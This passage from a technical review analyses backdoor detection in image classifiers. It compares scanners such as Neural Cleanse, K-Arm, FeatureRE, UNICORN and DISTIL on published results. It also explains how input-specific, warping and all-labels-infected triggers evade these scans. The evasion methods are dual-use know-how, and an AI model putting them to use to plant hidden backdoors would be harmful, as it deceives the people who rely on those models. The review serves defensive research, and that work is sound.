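| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | – | 341 | 291 | 204 |

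Scheduling alone reduced the time by 56% in round 1 and by more than 93% in the later rounds, which had more labels and source-specific Trojans. Adding pre-screening brought the reduction above 99% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. On ImageNet models with universal triggers, the average scan took 61 hours with Neural Cleanse, about 5 hours with K-Arm and less than 4 minutes with K-Arm and pre-screening.

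An attacker can train a model to try to evade pre-screening. Shen and colleagues built models that suppress the target label's output on clean images. Moderate suppression reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70% and the models' ordinary accuracy from 80% to 71%. Stronger suppression reduced detection to 40% and accuracy to 66%. A recipient who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the drop, but someone with an unfamiliar model for an unusual task might not.

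Having many labels also causes trouble for scanners that learn from example models. Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, create two images for each label, one that maximises the model's output for that label and one that minimises it, and train a classifier to recognise Trojaned models from these images. With 1,000 labels there are 2,000 images, which may be too many for the classifier to handle. They therefore replace the images with 11 summary statistics for each pixel position, such as the mean and the median, so that the classifier's input stays the same size however many labels there are. The scanner still has to create the images, and the user needs clean and Trojaned example models for the same task.

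#### Searching without choosing a label

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoid looping over labels. A universal trigger sends all images to one label, so it also makes the model's outputs for different images nearly identical. Their scanner searches for a small patch that does this, without specifying which label the images should end up with. It minimises

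Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖ + λ·|α|

where the sum runs over pairs of images carrying the patch, f gives the model's probabilities for all the labels, and |α| is the sum of the patch's opacity values. One search covers every possible target label.

The verdict depends on how varied the predicted labels remain, as measured by the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of images that the model assigns to label i. The entropy is 0 if all the images get the same label and 5.4 if they are spread evenly over 43 labels. If a trigger works on at least 99% of images, the entropy can't exceed 0.135 with 43 labels, so Harikumar and colleagues use that as the threshold for traffic signs.

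The experiment used 50 clean and 50 Trojaned models for each of two datasets. The entropy was at most 0.011 for the Trojaned models and at least 2.55 for the clean ones, so the scanner classified every model correctly. Neural Cleanse also flagged every Trojaned model, even though the triggers worked anywhere in the image. This supports the earlier argument that a trigger's movement alone doesn't necessarily defeat Neural Cleanse. But its reported score on traffic signs implies that it also flagged about 47 of the 50 clean models.

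The method scanned ten traffic-sign models in about 2 hours, while Neural Cleanse took more than 9. It ran one forty-third as many searches, but each took nearly ten times as long, so it saved less than 80% of the time. At those rates, it would save almost no time on a model with ten labels and a great deal on one with 1,000.

The clean separation also depends on a limit on patch size, since a large enough patch works on clean models too.

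The larger drawback is that the method can find fewer kinds of Trojan. Harikumar and colleagues assume one target label and leave models with several to future work. An all-to-all trigger would defeat the entropy test. If the trigger makes the model label every 3 as a 4, every 4 as a 5 and so on, the predictions for a balanced set of digits are still balanced, and their entropy is as high as it was without the trigger.

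## Triggers that change with the input, and why the standard scan misses them

Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that send nearly every clean image to the same label. An attacker can instead use a trigger that looks different each time, and papers that introduce such dynamic triggers usually report that the standard scan misses them. The reason depends on what varies. Some attackers choose the pattern and location at random, and every resulting trigger works on every image. Others compute a separate trigger for each image and train the model not to respond to that trigger on any other image. Still others apply one fixed operation, such as a slight warp, which changes different pixels in different images.

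### Patterns and places drawn from a set

Salem and colleagues built three attacks in which both the trigger's pattern and its location vary. The simplest, Random Backdoor, fills a small square with random pixel values and places it at one of a few preset locations. The attacker generates a new pattern for every poisoned training image, so the network can't rely on memorising one and has to learn something more general, perhaps that a square of noise in a certain area means "airplane".

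The Backdoor Generating Network, or BaN, uses a small neural network to turn random numbers into trigger patterns. The attacker trains this generator together with the classifier, so the generator learns to make patterns that the classifier learns easily. The training does not reward variety, and on handwritten digits the patterns looked almost the same. Salem and colleagues added a layer that randomly switches off parts of the generator, which made the patterns more varied without weakening the attack.

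Random Backdoor and BaN need a separate area of the image for each target label, because the trigger pattern doesn't indicate which label the attacker wants. A conditional version, c-BaN, removes this restriction by giving the generator the target label as an extra input, so triggers for different labels can appear in the same locations.

All three attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of celebrities. The Trojaned CIFAR-10 models were about 92% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. The trigger locations varied less than the word "dynamic" suggests. The main experiments used four, and c-BaN still worked with 16. When Salem and colleagues allowed the trigger to go anywhere in the image, the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean images both dropped significantly.

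### Why Neural Cleanse passed these models

Salem and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models from all three datasets and ABS on the CIFAR-10 models. Neither scanner flagged any of them, and several Trojaned models had a lower anomaly index than the clean model. They say this is because the triggers aren't static and because every label is infected. They had also trained models with a single target label, but they report scans only of the models with every label infected, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

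The inequality behind Neural Cleanse, δ(t) ≤ |T|, helps separate them. It holds if the planted trigger T works on every image, as it does in Random Backdoor. A scanner can put one 5 by 5 square of noise in the same place on every image, even if the attacker never uses the same square twice. This is a static trigger of size 25, and the model responds to it. If only one label were infected, it should stand out as it would with an ordinary patch.

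When squares of the same size infect every label, all the labels have equally small triggers, so none stands out. This would also explain why some of the Trojaned models had a lower index than the clean one. The number of infected labels is therefore the more likely reason that Neural Cleanse missed these models.

It explains the failure of ABS less well, because ABS doesn't compare trigger sizes across labels. A network that responds to any square of noise may lack the single revealing neuron that ABS looks for, but nobody seems to have tested this.

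Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, provide a useful test with a single target label. One of their attacks is BadNets with a fixed trigger. Another, Targeted Backdoor, puts the trigger in a random place in each training image, so that it works wherever the attacker puts it. The table shows the average anomaly index of the target label:

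| Scanner | Fixed place | Random place |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 2.44 |
| TABOR | 3.26 | 2.15 |
| ABS | 3.02 | 15.55 |

This is nearly a paired test, which the other evidence on moving triggers lacks, though the two attacks may differ in other details. All three scanners still detected the backdoor when the trigger moved, but Neural Cleanse and TABOR did so by a smaller margin. Their scores for the moving trigger had standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.29, so some models probably scored below the threshold of 2.

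The planted trigger was 3 by 3 pixels, so its size was 9. Neural Cleanse found a trigger of size 3.53 when the planted trigger's location was random and 4.98 when it was fixed. This fits the earlier argument that a movable trigger gives the search more solutions.

### A scanner that still noticed

MNTD, a classifier trained on example models to tell clean ones from Trojaned ones, did better than Neural Cleanse and ABS on the models with every label infected. Salem and colleagues trained 50 copies of MNTD. At the default threshold, 49 copies flagged the Random Backdoor model, 37 flagged the BaN model and 49 flagged the c-BaN model.

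These are shares of MNTD copies, so they don't measure how many different Trojaned models MNTD would detect. Salem and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for this test. The average score fell from 67 for static triggers to between 0.5 and 3.1 for the three dynamic attacks, much closer to the cutoff between a detection and a miss. When the researchers adapted c-BaN to evade MNTD, only one of the 50 copies still flagged the model.

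### A trigger that works on one image only

In Nguyen and Tran's attack, by contrast, each image has its own trigger, which is meant to fail on any other image. A generator g takes a clean image x and returns a mask and a pattern, which the attacker blends into x with the usual trigger equation. Nguyen and Tran call such an attack input-aware, and strict if it also meets two conditions for any two different images x₁ and x₂.

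The first condition, diversity, requires different images to get clearly different triggers:

‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ > ε

The double bars measure the distance between two images or two triggers, and ε is some fixed positive number.

The other condition, nonreusability, requires the model to ignore a trigger made for a different image. If y₁ is the correct label of x₁, then

f(x₁ with trigger g(x₂)) = y₁

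Nguyen and Tran train the generator and the classifier together on three kinds of example. Clean images keep their correct labels, and images with their own triggers get the target label. Images with a trigger made for a different image also keep their correct labels, which trains the network to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. They call this last part the cross-trigger test.

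A separate penalty encourages the generator to make different triggers for different images. It is the distance between two images divided by the distance between their triggers. If two images are 10 units apart and their triggers are 0.5 units apart, the penalty is 20. If the generator moves the triggers 5 units apart, the penalty falls to 2.

The trained models behaved as intended on test images that neither network had seen before:

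| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success with the image's own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

The last column shows how well the triggers meet the nonreusability condition. It is slightly lower than the first, by 6.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so borrowed triggers caused some errors. This is an average over random pairs of images, so a few triggers could still work on many images. But a typical borrowed trigger flipped far fewer than the 99% of images that Neural Cleanse requires.

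Heat maps of the pixels that most influenced the network give some idea of how it recognises a matching trigger. The maps centred on the trigger for BadNets and two other earlier attacks, but spread over the picture for the input-specific attack. Nguyen and Tran explain that they spread because the network has to compare the trigger with the image content.

This attack requires more from the attacker than a fixed patch does. Salem and colleagues point out that it requires control over training, whereas their own attacks can also work through poisoned data alone. The attacker also has to run the generator on each image before it reaches the model. That seems feasible for a photograph uploaded to a website, but much harder for a stop sign that a passing car will photograph from an unknown angle. The need to control training is less of an obstacle where offline scans are meant to be used, because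 whoever supplies a finished model usually trained it.

### Why size no longer gives the trigger away

Suppose a scanner has three clean images, of a dog, a ship and a frog, each 32 by 32 pixels. The target label is "airplane". The attacker's generator makes trigger A for the dog, B for the ship and C for the frog. Each is an opaque patch of size 16, and each is in a different place. A model that meets the strict conditions gives these answers:

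| Image | With trigger A | With trigger B | With trigger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | airplane | dog | dog |
| Ship | ship | airplane | ship |
| Frog | frog | frog | airplane |

The attacker succeeds on every image, using a trigger of size 16 each time. Neural Cleanse, however, needs a single trigger that fills a whole column with "airplane", and none of the three does. Without such a T of size 16, the inequality δ(t) ≤ |T| no longer guarantees that the airplane label has a small trigger.

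The scanner could put all three patches on every image, which would make a mask of size 48. Each image would then carry its own trigger and two that the network has learned to ignore on that image, so the result is hard to predict. With a hundred images, the patches would not fit, because their total size would be 1,600 and each image has only 1,024 pixels. Even if a mask did work on those hundred images, there would be no particular reason to expect it to work on the next one.

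δ still can't be much more than 1,024, because replacing the whole image with a picture of an airplane will make almost any model output "airplane". But this much weaker bound applies to every label, infected or not, so it doesn't help tell them apart. If the infected label in the earlier ten-label example had a smallest universal trigger of size 100 instead of 30, its anomaly index would drop from 8.7 to about 0.2.

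If a scanner searches for a separate trigger for each image, it also succeeds on clean models and uninfected labels, because it finds adversarial examples. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

When triggers change with the input, a small universal trigger is not guaranteed to exist, but one still might. The network may have learned something that many of the attacker's triggers share, and one patch might be enough to exploit it. *Lilith* (2026) describes research on whether triggers still work after changes in size or opacity, and concludes from it that a backdoor need not depend on an exact copy of its trigger. An attacker who wants to hide from Neural Cleanse has to train the model to be less tolerant of changes to the trigger, and experiments can show whether that training worked.

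### Variation without nonreusability

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on their models for all three datasets, and the anomaly index was below 2 each time. They explain that the trigger changes from image to image, so no small pattern activates the backdoor on every image. This result alone would not show which feature of the attack kept the index low.

A second experiment on CIFAR-10 answers that question. They trained a version without the cross-trigger examples but kept the diversity penalty, so different images still got different triggers. Attack success and clean accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy with borrowed triggers fell to about 10%. A model that gives every image the target label would get the same score, since a tenth of the test images belong to that class, so each trigger now worked on nearly every image. Neural Cleanse gave this model an index of 9.43 and flagged it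 easily.

This comparison is the best evidence on why the standard scan fails. Both versions had one target label and a different trigger for each image, and the scan missed only the version whose triggers didn't work on other images. Changing the trigger from image to image therefore evades the scan only if the triggers can't be reused. The main weakness is that the experiment seems to have used only one model of each version, on one dataset.

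Neural Cleanse detected both Targeted Backdoor, which varied the trigger's location, and the version without the cross-trigger test, which varied its pattern. Both had a single target label. The same kinds of variation therefore seem unlikely to have hidden Random Backdoor, and the fact that every label was infected again looks like the better explanation.

The diversity penalty and the cross-trigger test depend on each other. When Nguyen and Tran kept the cross-trigger test but removed the penalty, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The classifier then had to assign both the target label and the correct label to the same kind of input, and its accuracy stayed at 10%. When they removed both, the attack worked but behaved like BadNets.

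Joint training could also explain the low index, because an attacker who tunes a trigger and a model together may hide even a static trigger. *TrojanZoo* includes such an attack, called IMC, and reports an average index of 1.66 with Neural Cleanse and 1.89 with TABOR, both below the threshold, although ABS gave 3.15. But the version without the cross-trigger test also trained its generator and classifier together, and it was the easiest to detect. Joint training alone therefore doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse missed the strict attack.

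Nguyen and Tran also built all-to-all versions, with attack success rates of 93% to 98%, and Neural Cleanse missed those as well. Those results add little evidence that changing the trigger with the input defeats the scan, because infecting every label can be enough to defeat it.

### An attack that leaves the weights alone

Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) also tested Neural Cleanse with the same kind of trigger generator in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*. In their attack, EVAS, the attacker publishes only a network architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), chosen because networks built on it are easy to fool. The victim trains the network on clean data, and the attacker then trains a generator to produce triggers for it.

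| Dataset | Anomaly index from Neural Cleanse | Attack success on EVAS architecture | Attack success on an ordinary architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 82% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.62 | 61% | 54% |
| ImageNet16 | 0.67 | 56% | 42% |

Pang and colleagues attribute the low indices to the assumption that one trigger works on all images. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Nobody trained these networks to respond to a trigger, and the attack often failed, so there may have been little for any scanner to find.

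The last column, which is for ResNet-18, is more informative than the indices. ResNet-18 is a standard architecture that nobody had chosen for its weakness. Even with clean training data and no tampering, a generator fooled it on 60% of CIFAR-10 images. These triggers are adversarial examples made by a network. On CIFAR-100, the EVAS architecture was only 7 percentage points easier to fool than ResNet-18, and it is debatable whether such a small difference should count as a backdoor.

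### One warp, different pixels

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warping of the image as the trigger. A fixed warping field sets a small shift for each point, and the warped image takes its colour at that point from the shifted position in the original. The shifts change smoothly across the image, so the result looks faintly distorted and nothing appears to have been added.

The same field works on every image, so WaNet isn't input-specific in the strict sense. But its effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels, and a short row shows why one mask and pattern can't reproduce it. Suppose the warp takes each value from half a pixel to the right, which means averaging two neighbours, and the last pixel stays as it is:

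| Original row | Warped row |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 200, 200 | 10, 105, 200, 200 |
| 10, 10, 10, 200 | 10, 10, 105, 200 |

The second pixel starts at 10 in both rows, but it becomes 105 in one and stays at 10 in the other. With a fixed mask m and pattern d, the pixel's new value depends only on its old value, so no choice of m and d can produce both rows.

The inequality therefore fails for a different reason than it does with input-specific triggers. A single change works on every image, but Neural Cleanse cannot search for that kind of change, and it has no mask whose size could serve as |T|. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) groups warping with faint overlays, as triggers spread over the input that Neural Cleanse can miss. Overlays differ from warping because they have a mask, but it is too large to stand out.

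#### The network's own shortcut

A network trained on warped images may not learn the warp. In the first version of WaNet, Nguyen and Tran trained only on clean images with correct labels and warped images with the target label. The attack worked, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored models. For the target label on CIFAR-10, it found a small scatter of separate points, whereas for a clean model it found a large shape resembling an airplane.

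They conclude that the network had learned pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the distortion. These traces probably come from averaging neighbouring pixels. A few altered pixels could imitate them, so the label had a small universal trigger.

To remove this shortcut, Nguyen and Tran added training images with altered versions of the warp and kept their correct labels, which they call the noise mode. An altered warp leaves similar traces in the pixels, so the network can no longer rely on those traces and has to recognise the particular distortion. The cross-trigger test in their input-specific attack serves the same purpose, because it also trains the network to ignore near misses.

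With the noise mode, the attack succeeded on 98.8% to 99.9% of images across four datasets. The anomaly index was below 2 on all four, and on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for the clean model. The patterns Neural Cleanse found also looked much more like those from clean models. Both versions used the same kind of warp and target label, so the comparison suggests that the scan had been detecting the network's shortcut rather than the warp.

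The pixel-wise search by Tao and colleagues flagged public WaNet models that Neural Cleanse had missed, so the noise mode may not remove every shortcut. A model that Neural Cleanse misses may still have a small universal trigger.

#### How visible the warp is

Larger patches are easier for people to notice, but warping can change the entire picture and still be hard to notice. After explaining how each attack worked, Nguyen and Tran showed 40 people a mixture of 25 traffic-sign images and their altered copies. People misjudged 28% of the images when the attack was WaNet, which uses warping, compared with 2.6% to 7.7% for four other attacks. They took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so they did notice some distortions, such as a round sign that wasn't quite round.

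The attack also worked on 96% of the 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone. They had warped the images digitally before displaying them, so the test doesn't show that anyone could get the same effect by warping a real object.

#### Invisible perturbations for each image

ISSBA, another attack from 2021, adds a faint perturbation that differs from image to image. *Lilith* groups it with Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, among attacks that make triggers more diverse. The control experiment for the input-aware attack gives a reason for caution about such groupings. If the perturbation made for one image also works on others, it can serve as a universal trigger, although a faint perturbation over the whole image may still have a mask too large to stand out in the scan. To find out which assumption an attack breaks, one has to test its triggers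 on images they weren't made for, because a name such as "sample-specific" doesn't show whether they work there.

### What a larger benchmark adds

The 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues includes input-aware triggers, WaNet and ISSBA, mostly with a single target label. It reports one detection rate per dataset, covering all the attacks, so it doesn't show how Neural Cleanse did on each attack. Yu and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse does well on BadNets but fails to detect the more complex attacks.

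Their own totals allow a rough check. On CIFAR-10, there were 180 Trojaned models, 18 for each of ten attacks. Yu and colleagues class four of those attacks as input-space, which covers patches and overlays, and six as feature-space, which covers image-dependent changes such as warping. Neural Cleanse flagged 95 models. At most 72 of those were input-space models, so it must have flagged at least 23 of the 108 feature-space models.

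| Dataset | Feature-space models | Fewest that Neural Cleanse can have flagged | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 108 | 23 (21%) | 18% |
| German traffic signs | 432 | 102 (24%) | 13% |
| TinyImageNet | 160 | 75 (47%) | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the minimum is close to the false-alarm rate, which is consistent with a scanner that barely distinguishes these models from clean ones. On TinyImageNet, the minimum is about three times as high, so Neural Cleanse must have detected many feature-space Trojans there. But those models covered four attacks, including input-aware triggers and WaNet, and all the detections could come from the other two.

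The figures for traffic signs and TinyImageNet also overstate how well the scanner works. To save time, Yu and colleagues ran the search only on the presumed target label in those datasets, which a recipient of the model couldn't do. Still, the claim that Neural Cleanse fails on complex triggers is too strong as a general rule. A better test would be to train matched models with and without nonreusable triggers on several datasets, but no published benchmark seems to include this comparison.

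### Which assumption each attack breaks

The attacks fall into place according to whether one mask and pattern can activate the backdoor on every image:

| Attack | Does one small patch work on all images? | Assumption it breaks | Result with Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random place, one target label | Yes | None, if the model responds in every place | Detected |
| Different patterns that work on any image, one target label | Yes | None | Detected |
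| Random patterns and places, every label infected | Yes, for each label | Few labels are infected | Missed |
| Strict input-specific triggers | Not necessarily | The same trigger works on every input | Missed |
| WaNet without the noise mode | Yes, through a shortcut | None in practice | Detected |
| WaNet with the noise mode | Perhaps, but harder to find | The trigger replaces or blends pixels | Missed |

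Each of the two "detected" results for dynamic triggers comes from a single experiment, and a large or faint trigger could still go undetected because of its size.

Even the attacks that defeat the patch search apply the same operation to every image, a single warp in WaNet and a single generator in the strict attack. A scanner could in principle search for that operation instead of a patch, but there are many more possibilities. For a 32 by 32 colour image, a mask and a pattern contain 4,096 adjustable numbers. The pattern generator that Pang, Li and colleagues used has more than 700,000 weights, going by the sizes of its layers. A search with that much freedom will also find triggers for clean models, as the 60% success rate on an ordinary ResNet-18 shows. The scanner therefore has to restrict the operations it considers, and each restriction adds an assumption about the attacker.

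## Searching for a transformation instead of a patch

Warping and input-specific triggers change different pixels in each image, which can hide them from Neural Cleanse. But the model still gives these images the same label, so some pattern in its activations may stay constant. For this reason, several scanners published since 2022 let the trigger alter each image differently and constrain the network's activations instead.

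### A constant inside the network

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes FeatureRE, which splits the network in two after its last convolutional layer. Part A turns an image into a list of activations, called features, and part B turns those features into label probabilities.

Suppose there are only four features, and the trigger is a warp:

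| Image | Features without the trigger | Features with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 1, 7, 2 |
| Ship | 0, 4, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 7, 1 |

The warp changes different pixels in the two images, but the third feature becomes 7 both times. In a space with one axis for each feature, the points whose third value is 7 form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in three dimensions. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that a working trigger has to produce something like this, because the model gives the target label whatever else is in the image. They plotted the features of CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of Trojan, and most images with the trigger lay near a hyperplane, while clean images did not. They had chosen the neurons for one axis because those neurons mattered most to the Trojan, so high values there are unsurprising. The similarity of the values from image to image is more informative.

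FeatureRE searches for an image transformation F and a mask m over the features, minimising

ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·a + m·d))

Here a = A(x) is the list of features of a clean image, and d is the average of A(F(x)) over the clean images. This is the usual trigger equation, moved inside the network. In the example, m selects the third feature and d sets it to 7. The transformation F is a U-Net, a kind of network that turns one image into another, so it can make a different change to each image. The search has three limits:

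- The transformed image must stay close to the original, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after the usual rescaling of pixel values.
- The selected features must have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across the transformed images, which keeps them near one hyperplane.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE reports a Trojan if the feature pattern flips the model's predictions on more than 80% of the clean images. It tests this by pasting the pattern into the images' features rather than running the transformed images through the whole model, so the transformation F affects the verdict only through the average features it produces.

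Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on 20 Trojaned CIFAR-10 models for each of four attacks. The table shows how many each scanner detected, and how many of 20 clean models it wrongly flagged:

| Scanner | Patch | Colour filter | WaNet | Input-specific | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
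| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

All four attacks have the same number of false alarms, so the clean models were probably the same 20 each time. The paper's headline accuracy of 93% also includes two smaller tests on WaNet, in which FeatureRE detected 9 of 10 Trojaned models on handwritten digits and 8 of 10 on traffic signs, with one false alarm among 20 clean models. FeatureRE also detected 9 of 10 all-to-all models, which it can do because it searches each pair of source and target labels separately.

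Looping over pairs takes time, even with K-Arm's scheduler choosing among them. A scan averaged about 9 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 hours on a 200-class version of ImageNet. FeatureRE also needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy fell significantly with fewer.

The method's main assumption is that the trigger leaves a signature separate from the ordinary features. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models to mix the two, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a recipient might notice.

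### Learning a space in which the trigger is a patch

FeatureRE restricts the size of the image change but not its form. The same group took a different approach a year later. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern but let the search choose how to represent the image before applying them:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·d)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, this is the original trigger equation.

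A brightening filter shows why the extra step helps. Suppose the filter replaces each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its square root, so 0.04 becomes 0.2, 0.25 becomes 0.5 and 0.81 becomes 0.9. A fixed mask and pattern can't reproduce this, because they always give a straight line when the new value is plotted against the old one, and these three points don't lie on one. But if φ takes the logarithm of each pixel, the square root halves that logarithm, which is the same as setting m = 0.5 and d = 0.

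The representation that suits the attacker's trigger is unknown, so UNICORN learns one. It uses two U-Nets as φ and φ⁻¹ and adjusts them together with the mask and pattern. Converting an image to the new representation and back must return almost the same image. The mask can cover only about 10% of the new representation, so the search must find one that concentrates the trigger in a few values. The logarithm would exceed this limit because its mask is 0.5 everywhere. The altered image must also score above 0.85 for structural similarity, a measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical images.

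The last condition concerns the network's internal activations. UNICORN picks out up to 10% of the activations in a late layer as the ones that carry the trigger. It takes those from an image with the candidate trigger and the rest from a different clean image. The model should still give the target label for this mixture.

Wang, Mei and colleagues explain that without an internal condition, the search finds general transformations unrelated to the backdoor. In an experiment on one architecture, removing the condition reduced the average success rate of the inverted triggers from 94% to 65%. The learned representation also matters. Adding the internal condition to Neural Cleanse without that representation raised accuracy on models with a filter trigger only from 52.5% to 55%.

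#### What the 95.6% measures

UNICORN's best-known result is that its inverted triggers succeed on 95.6% of images on average, across eight attacks and nine architectures. Reese and colleagues repeat this figure in their account of the TrojAI programme. The figure measures how well the search recovers a working trigger from a model known to be Trojaned. It doesn't show whether the search would fail on a clean model, because a scanner that found an equally successful transformation in every clean model could get the same score.

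A smaller test in the paper's appendix does include clean models. UNICORN flagged a model as Trojaned if the inverted trigger for any label succeeded on more than 90% of images. It flagged 19 of 20 models with a patch, all 20 with a colour filter, 18 of 20 with WaNet, and one of 20 clean models. These results are about as good as FeatureRE's on the same kinds of trigger.

The test used only ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the 90% rule might work less well elsewhere. In five of the larger experiment's 88 combinations of attack, architecture and dataset, the inverted trigger succeeded on only 82% to 88% of images, so the rule would probably have missed those models.

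UNICORN still loops over target labels and needs ten clean images per class. A scan takes 2.7 times as long as one with Neural Cleanse. The eight attacks used to test it included warping and three colour filters, but no strict input-specific attack.

### Starting from the clean features

A defender has examples of clean images but none of the trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, therefore begin with the features that clean images need. Their method, BTI-DBF, first finds a feature mask m by minimising

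ℓ(y, B(m·a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·a))

where y is the image's correct label. The first term is small if the selected features are enough to classify the image correctly. The minus sign makes the search favour a mask whose leftover features give wrong answers. Those leftover features are where BTI-DBF expects to find the backdoor.

It then trains a generator G that makes a small change to each image. The change should leave the selected features alone and move the leftover ones as far as possible:

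minimise ‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

Neither formula contains a target label, so BTI-DBF needs only one search, however many labels the model has. On CIFAR-10, the search took about a minute, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took. The suspected target is the label the model most often gives to the generated images.

For each of six attacks, Xu, Huang and colleagues built ten CIFAR-10 models with different targets and ran BTI-DBF five times on each model. It identified the correct target in 98% to 100% of the runs. However, they measured this only on Trojaned models, and even a clean model must give some label to the generated images most often. Using BTI-DBF as a scanner therefore requires a threshold for how many of these images must get the same label before the model counts as Trojaned.

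Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found a problem with the first formula. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the search can select nearly every feature as clean and leave almost nothing for the backdoor. In a model with a patch trigger, the mask had a size of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. They added a penalty on mask size, which reduced it to 2,259. The table shows the number of models each version flagged out of 20:

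| Version | Clean | Patch | Faint overlay | WaNet | Input-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BTI-DBF | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| With mask penalty | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

The original version's poor results are surprising, given how often it named the right target in its developers' own test. Deciding whether a model is Trojaned is harder than naming the most likely target in a model known to be Trojaned, but that may not explain the whole difference.

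BTI-DBF can also have trouble with triggers spread over the whole picture. In *REFINE* (2025), it recovers a patch well, but when the planted trigger is a faint overlay, it produces something very different. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces an attack with a dense pattern over the entire image. The attacked model's answers for the images BTI-DBF generated were spread almost evenly over the classes. The paper suggests that the trigger overlaps the image content everywhere, which makes its features hard to separate. A scanner that looked for one dominant label would miss this backdoor, and could also miss one in an all-to-all model, whose trigger sends images to every label.

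The separation also depends on where the network is split. On models with input-specific triggers, BTI-DBF identified the correct target every time using the last convolutional layer, but only 8% to 32% of the time using three earlier layers. The main experiments used 5% of the training images (250 per class on CIFAR-10), far more than FeatureRE or UNICORN needs. The method still worked fairly well with 1%.

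### Drawing candidates with an image generator

DISTIL, which appeared in 2025, limits the search to pictures that a diffusion model can produce. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into an image through many small corrections. *DISTIL* uses the model under test to steer those corrections. For each pair of source and target labels, it does the following:

1. Start from random noise.
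2. At each correction, steer the picture toward one that the tested model rates as more like the target label and less like the source label. Add a little random noise as well.
3. Keep the finished picture if the tested model gives it a target probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise try again, up to a limit.
4. Add the picture to clean images from the source class. The score is the average probability of the target label minus that of the source label.

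If the picture gives average probabilities of 0.85 for the target and 0.10 for the source, the score is 0.75. If they are 0.20 and 0.70, the score is −0.50. DISTIL reports a Trojan if any pair's score exceeds a threshold.

The scoring step uses images from the source class, so the paper's term "data-free" describes only how the method creates the pictures. The user also needs a diffusion model that can generate something close enough to the trigger.

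The loop over pairs is slow. Models in TrojAI's round 11 have up to 130 classes, or 16,770 ordered pairs, and *DISTIL* reports an average scanning time of 14.4 hours for that round. A faster version took 0.2 hours by trying only one source class for each target, the one whose features differ most from the target's.

On a benchmark of standard attacks on CIFAR-10, DISTIL's accuracy was 95% for patches and 84% for WaNet. The comparison on TrojAI's image classifiers was mixed:

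| Scanner | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 91% | 90% | 76% | 82% | 79% | 62% |
| UNICORN | 72% | 66% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 49% |
| BTI-DBF | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% | 57% | 54% |
| DISTIL | 83% | 83% | 80% | 78% | 85% | 80% |

The paper's main text labels these figures accuracy, but its supplement gives the same numbers for DISTIL as ROC-AUC. One of the labels must be wrong, so the figures are safer to use as a rough comparison than as error rates. They still suggest that DISTIL handles the later rounds better, which have more classes and more complicated triggers. UNICORN and BTI-DBF did little better than guessing on those rounds, although both had done well on CIFAR-10 models in their developers' tests.

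DISTIL also scored 64% on TrojAI's object detectors, while the other scanners in the comparison scored 54% or less. The comparison didn't include ODSCAN, which did far better in its developers' own test on TrojAI detectors.

### How a flexible search can convict a clean model

A loosely constrained search can also find transformations that fool a clean model, as Pang and colleagues' trigger generator did. A scanner therefore needs a way to rule out transformations that would succeed without a backdoor.

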